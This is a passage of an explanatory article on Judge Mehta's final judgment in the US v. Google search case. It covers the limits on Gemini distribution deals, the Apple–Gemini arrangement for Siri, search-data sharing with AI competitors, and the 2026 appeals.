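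These terms seem to rule out the original Samsung agreement, at least in the United States. Google had told the court in September that the agreement complied with Google's own draft because it was non-exclusive and Samsung could leave every year. The final judgment prohibits a three-year contract even with a yearly exit. It also bars Google from making payment for the side key depend on Samsung giving Gemini the voice command. Google could pay for the side key alone for a year while Samsung sold the voice command to Perplexity. The judgment was to take effect on February 3, 2026, 60 days after entry, and last six years. Its limit on contract length covers existing agreements as well as new ones, so Google would have had to change the US terms but could keep the old ones in other countries.

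Some Gemini deals remain outside these limits. Mehta excluded laptops that run Google's ChromeOS from the rules on devices, because Chrome is an essential part of them and the plaintiffs had never challenged those contracts. He also rejected the plaintiffs' proposed general ban on "any exclusive contract" for Google's products as too vague to enforce. Google may still deliver Search, Assistant and Gemini in a single software package, as long as a partner can switch off whatever it has declined to license.

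### Gemini and Apple's Siri

In a joint statement with Apple on January 12, 2026, Google (2026) announced a multi-year collaboration in which Apple would base the next generation of its AI models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple's new models would support features including a more personalised Siri, planned for that year. Apple said it had carefully evaluated its options and chosen Gemini as the most capable foundation. The companies did not disclose the price, but The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models* (2026) cited earlier reports that Apple could pay Google about $1 billion a year.

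On the terms announced, the multi-year deal between Google and Apple probably falls outside both the one-year limit and the rule on Apple's defaults. The one-year limit applies when an agreement requires or pays for the distribution of a "Google GenAI Product", which the judgment defines as one "offered by Google". Siri is Apple's product, and AppleInsider's *Google confirms that it won't get Apple user data* (2026) explained that Apple was using Gemini in its own models and was not replacing Siri with Google's chatbot.

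The plaintiffs could argue the opposite. The definition of a generative AI product includes any "software, service, feature, tool, functionality", and Google supplies the technology Siri would use to answer questions. The judgment also counts preferential licensing terms and technical support as things of value, so Google might breach the rules even if Apple is the one paying, for example by giving Apple a discount for making the Gemini app the default in several places. The argument is difficult if Google supplies only a model that Apple adapts and offers under its own name. It would be much stronger if Siri passed users' questions to the Gemini app.

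The deal could still keep other AI developers from supplying the technology behind Siri for several years, without the annual bidding that Mehta wanted for defaults. He designed that rule for a market in which Google paid for placement, whereas Apple is reportedly paying Google for technology. Whether or not Siri counts as a Google product, Google cannot give Apple better terms on condition that Apple keeps rival chatbots off its devices. The joint statement mentions no such condition.

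## AI chatbots as rivals: search data, milder remedies and the appeals

Judge Mehta thought chatbots might come to compete seriously with Google's search engine. This led him to let AI companies apply for Google's search data and search results, which Google opposed. It also gave him another reason to refuse the payment ban, as Google had asked. Both decisions are now on appeal.

### What AI companies can get from Google

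In 2025, AI developers could not count on Google for the search results that ground a chatbot's answers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that OpenAI asked Google for a grounding partnership and Google declined. Quality problems with other search providers then led OpenAI to build its own index. Google did agree to supply Meta, and it sold grounding to other companies through a cloud service called Vertex AI. Vertex customers received information from the search results but not the ranked results. The Gemini app received more, including parts of the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things.

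The final judgment requires Google to share some data from its web index, and some on how people use its search results, with qualified competitors. Google must also syndicate, or license, its results and search text ads to them. Mehta excluded advertising data and narrowed the other datasets that the plaintiffs had requested. He intended syndication to help companies compete while they developed their own search technology, and he largely kept Google's existing commercial terms. Google will receive payment for both the data and the syndication, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026).

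A small change in wording made AI companies eligible to be qualified competitors. The earlier definition required a plan to compete "in" the markets for general search or search text ads, and the final version changed "in" to "in or with". OpenAI could therefore qualify by offering a chatbot that takes questions away from Google, even if it never launches a search engine. An applicant must also meet data security standards, pose no risk to national security, and renew its certification every year.

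The judgment also created a Technical Committee to help the plaintiffs and the court enforce it. The committee's conflict-of-interest rules, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, name Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek among Google's competitors. A company on that list is not automatically a qualified competitor. DeepSeek, for example, is Chinese and might not pass the national security test.

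Google faces a similar duty in Europe. EU rules would require it to help OpenAI, other AI companies and rival search engines gain access to its services, according to *Google required to open up to AI, search engine rivals* (Gulf Times, July 2026).

### AI's part in refusing the payment ban and the Chrome sale

The plaintiffs wanted a payment ban because phone makers and browser developers would have to look elsewhere for revenue. Mehta agreed that a ban might help restore competition. He refused it mainly because Google's partners would lose money, in some cases a crippling amount, and because that loss might raise prices or lower quality in the phone and browser markets. He considered these two reasons sufficient. He also cited a study predicting that a ban would significantly reduce Google's share of searches but leave consumers worse off, because most of them preferred Google.

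Without a ban, Google could still pay more than its rivals because it made more money from searches, and Mehta admitted that this might weaken the other remedies. He hoped that Google would not outbid everyone now that generative AI had changed the market.

His findings partly supported that hope. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion, and Perplexity's valuation had risen from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2024. OpenAI had partnerships with Apple, T-Mobile and Yahoo. Apple received a share of revenue for building ChatGPT into its devices, so Google was not the only company that could pay partners. But Google had been paying about $26 billion a year for search defaults, and OpenAI's $40 billion would have covered only about a year and a half of those payments. Perplexity's deal with Motorola put its app on new phones, but not on the home screen.

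AI was therefore an additional reason for refusing the payment ban, and Mehta could have reached the same result without it. AI's influence is harder to find in his decision on Chrome. In summarizing that decision, he wrote that the plaintiffs "overreached" because Google had not used Chrome to impose any illegal restraint. The law firm Hughes Hubbard read the ruling differently, writing in *Court issues remedies ruling in United States v. Google search case* that Mehta had found a breakup difficult to justify in a market that AI was changing so quickly. AI may have made him more cautious in general, but his main objections to the Chrome sale would also apply in a slow-moving market.

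The pace of change probably also influenced the judgment's six-year term. In setting it, Mehta wrote that AI was "breaking barriers seemingly at light speed". He also expected the data-sharing remedies to take years to have much effect.

### Evidence that chatbots were replacing search

The best-known evidence was Eddy Cue's testimony in spring 2025 that Google searches in Safari had fallen. Safari is a major source of searches, so a fall there would matter. Cue attributed the decline to chatbots, but he was describing only one browser, and the search figures could not establish the cause. He also said that chatbots had to improve before they could compete with Google Search. Mehta concluded only that chatbots "may be having some impact".

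OpenAI estimated in December 2024 that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US chatbot market and Claude had 3%. Google estimated that on March 28, 2025, ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries, Meta AI more than 200 million, Gemini 140 million, Grok 75 million, DeepSeek 50 million and Perplexity 30 million. By Google's estimates, ChatGPT received about 71% of the queries to those six products and Gemini about 8%.

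The two estimates differ partly because OpenAI's breakdown did not list Meta AI, Grok or DeepSeek. Without those three, ChatGPT's share in Google's figures rises to about 88%. Both estimates show that Google was far behind OpenAI in chatbots, but they don't measure how many searches Google had lost, because people use chatbots for much besides search.

Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, acknowledged that US queries had risen by 1.5% to 2% since Google introduced AI Overviews. She also agreed that people who used the feature searched more and were more satisfied. The increase suggests that chatbots had not yet reduced Google searches overall. But it might have happened without AI Overviews, and Mehta said only that the feature had "potentially strengthened" Google's position.

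Google monitored whether Gemini was taking queries from its search engine and found no significant effect. OpenAI acknowledged in a document that people did not yet use ChatGPT for everything they did with a search engine. People rarely used chatbots to shop, which matters because shopping queries bring in advertising money. Witnesses from Google and Apple expected that to change, and OpenAI had already added a shopping feature to ChatGPT.

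This evidence supports treating chatbots as future rivals to search engines, but it gives much less reason to expect that they would reduce Google's dominance in search without court intervention.

### Reactions to the ruling

Many critics thought Mehta had trusted the market too much. Sandeep Vaheesan of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, argued in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026) that the remedies did not match the seriousness of Google's conduct. He was also responding to another judge's refusal to break up Google's advertising technology business. In a brief described in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief*, eight economists, lawyers and technologists urged the appeals court to strengthen the search remedy and questioned whether Google should be able to keep making the payments that had helped entrench its monopoly.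 Joel Thayer and Asad Ramzanali, two technology policy experts, also asked for a tougher remedy, in a brief that PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy* described as bipartisan.

The U.S. Department of Justice (DOJ) applied the argument to AI. It said Google can spend its search profits on keeping its defaults, while AI companies need good distribution for people to use their products instead of a search engine. Without good distribution, better search data will not help them much, as Bing's and Neeva's experience suggests. The DOJ also warned that a later payment ban might come too late, because AI is changing the market now.

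Defenders of the ruling can answer that the final judgment already forbids exclusive contracts and limits Gemini deals to one year, so a rival with a better chatbot can bid for placement on phones. That answer is less convincing if the rival cannot match Google's offer. But the DOJ's argument is weaker for chatbots than for search defaults, since ChatGPT became the leading chatbot while Google held most of the search defaults.

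By 2026 the critics could point to Gemini's growth. The American Economic Liberties Project, another anti-monopoly group, argued in *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* that this growth proved the remedies were too weak. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up about 54% from 650 million a year earlier. But ChatGPT grew almost as fast, from more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, an increase of up to 50%.

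The totals are not comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts only in a monthly figure. They also appear to be worldwide, while the judgment concerns the United States. Gemini has become a major chatbot, but Google could have gained those users by improving its models, building Gemini into its own products, or paying for placement. ChatGPT's growth suggests that Google had not shut out its main rival.

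Other critics thought Mehta had done too much. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, supported Google in the appeals court, arguing in *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) that the judgment extended to AI markets that the trial had never examined. Tom Wheeler and Bill Baer's *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (2025) called for forward-looking competition policy on AI outside the courts, which would not have to fit an earlier violation, as an antitrust remedy must.

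### Google's appeal

Google appealed on January 16, 2026. Its *Appellant-Cross-Appellee's Initial Principal Brief* (2026), filed on May 22, first asks the appeals court to overturn the finding that Google broke the law, which would void all the remedies. It argues that Apple and Mozilla chose the best search engine and remained free to promote others, and that Mehta defined the market too narrowly by leaving out specialised services that answer particular kinds of query.

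If the liability finding stands, Google asks the court to strike the data-sharing and syndication requirements. It says it would not challenge an order against repeating the conduct. The limits on Gemini contracts therefore appear likely to remain unless Google wins on liability.

Google's main objection to data sharing is that Mehta never measured how much its contracts had affected its market position, and relied instead on his confidence that they had contributed significantly to the monopoly. In Google's example, two courts are each 80% confident that illegal conduct won the defendant part of the market, but one puts that part at 5% of the market and the other at 45%. Google argues that the two courts should order different remedies, but that Mehta's approach could justify the same one.

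The example shows a real weakness, since one can be confident that an effect exists without knowing its size. The U.S. Department of Justice replied that the Microsoft rulings do not require measuring the size, which Mehta had also held. Mehta had found specific effects too, including a larger data advantage for Google, which data sharing directly addresses, and less reason for others to invest in search.

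Google also makes a narrower argument that even if Mehta could order it to help other search engines, he could not extend that help to companies that offer AI products but neither have nor plan a search engine. It repeats that AI products lie outside the monopolised markets, and notes that they did not exist when the plaintiffs sued and that Mehta had found the AI industry highly competitive. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) quotes Google as saying that AI companies were succeeding "without any need to free-ride on Google's success".

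The two sides also disagree about what the Microsoft case allows. Microsoft had suppressed web browsers because they could help other operating systems compete with Windows. Google says that a remedy may help products outside the monopolised market only if those products could help rivals compete inside it, as browsers could, and that nobody found chatbots would help rival search engines. The U.S. Department of Justice answered that chatbots can send users to search engines and also threaten Google directly. It pointed out that the appeals court had upheld extending the Microsoft order to server software.

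The DOJ also asked why Google accepted limits on its Gemini contracts if AI had no place in the remedy. Google could answer that those limits stop it from repeating its conduct, whereas data sharing makes it help other companies. But the Microsoft order also required such help, so the DOJ probably has the stronger argument here.

Google overstates its case when it claims its contracts could not have affected AI products. The contracts were still in force after ChatGPT appeared, and had left Motorola unsure whether it could work with another AI company. If Google won on this point alone, conventional search engines would still get the data. OpenAI might also try to qualify for it by arguing that its work on a search index shows it plans to offer a search engine.

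### The plaintiffs' appeal

The DOJ and the states appealed on February 3, 2026. The DOJ asks the appeals court to set aside Mehta's refusal to impose a payment ban and have him reconsider it. The DOJ does not seek to revive the investment notification rule in its brief. It also does not ask for a Chrome sale, although Economic Liberties described the appeal as seeking one.

The DOJ's argument rests on a 1961 Supreme Court decision that ordered the chemical company du Pont to sell its shares in General Motors. As the DOJ reads it, a judge must first decide what will restore competition, and may consider harm to third parties only when choosing among remedies that would restore it. Mehta refused the ban because of such harm without first deciding whether the other remedies would be enough. He had also found that Google's payments discouraged Apple from building its own search engine, and the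 DOJ says nothing in the judgment addresses that effect.

Mehta's own words help the DOJ, since he accepted that a ban might restore competition and that refusing it might weaken the other remedies. But a DOJ win would not guarantee a ban, because he could reconsider and find that data sharing, syndication and the contract limits are enough. He has also said he might revisit the ban later, though the parties disagree about whether circumstances would have to change first.

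A group of states led by Colorado filed its own brief on the ban in July, as MLex's *US states argue Google Search antitrust remedies didn't go far enough* (2026) reported. The states warned that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct," according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

### Data sharing during the appeals

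On the day it appealed, Google asked Mehta to suspend data sharing and syndication until the appeals were over. It did not ask him to suspend the limits on Gemini contracts, and it promised to prepare for the rest, according to PYMNTS. Data sharing is hard to undo because a competitor keeps what it has learned from Google's data.

On May 7, 2026, Mehta denied Google's request to stay the judgment. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reported that he did so because the data sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it might cause. He left Google free to ask again.

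Before Google shares any data, the parties have to settle how the system will work. A filing published by the U.S. Department of Justice shows that they submitted competing guidelines for certifying qualified competitors and handling complaints. In October 2026, Google told Mehta that the plaintiffs were demanding unreasonable measures beyond what he had envisaged, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. These details matter to AI companies because strict certification rules or long delays could make the data less useful to them.

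The DOJ and Google jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. When the DOJ filed its final brief on October 21, the court had not set a date, and Economic Liberties expected the hearing in early 2027.
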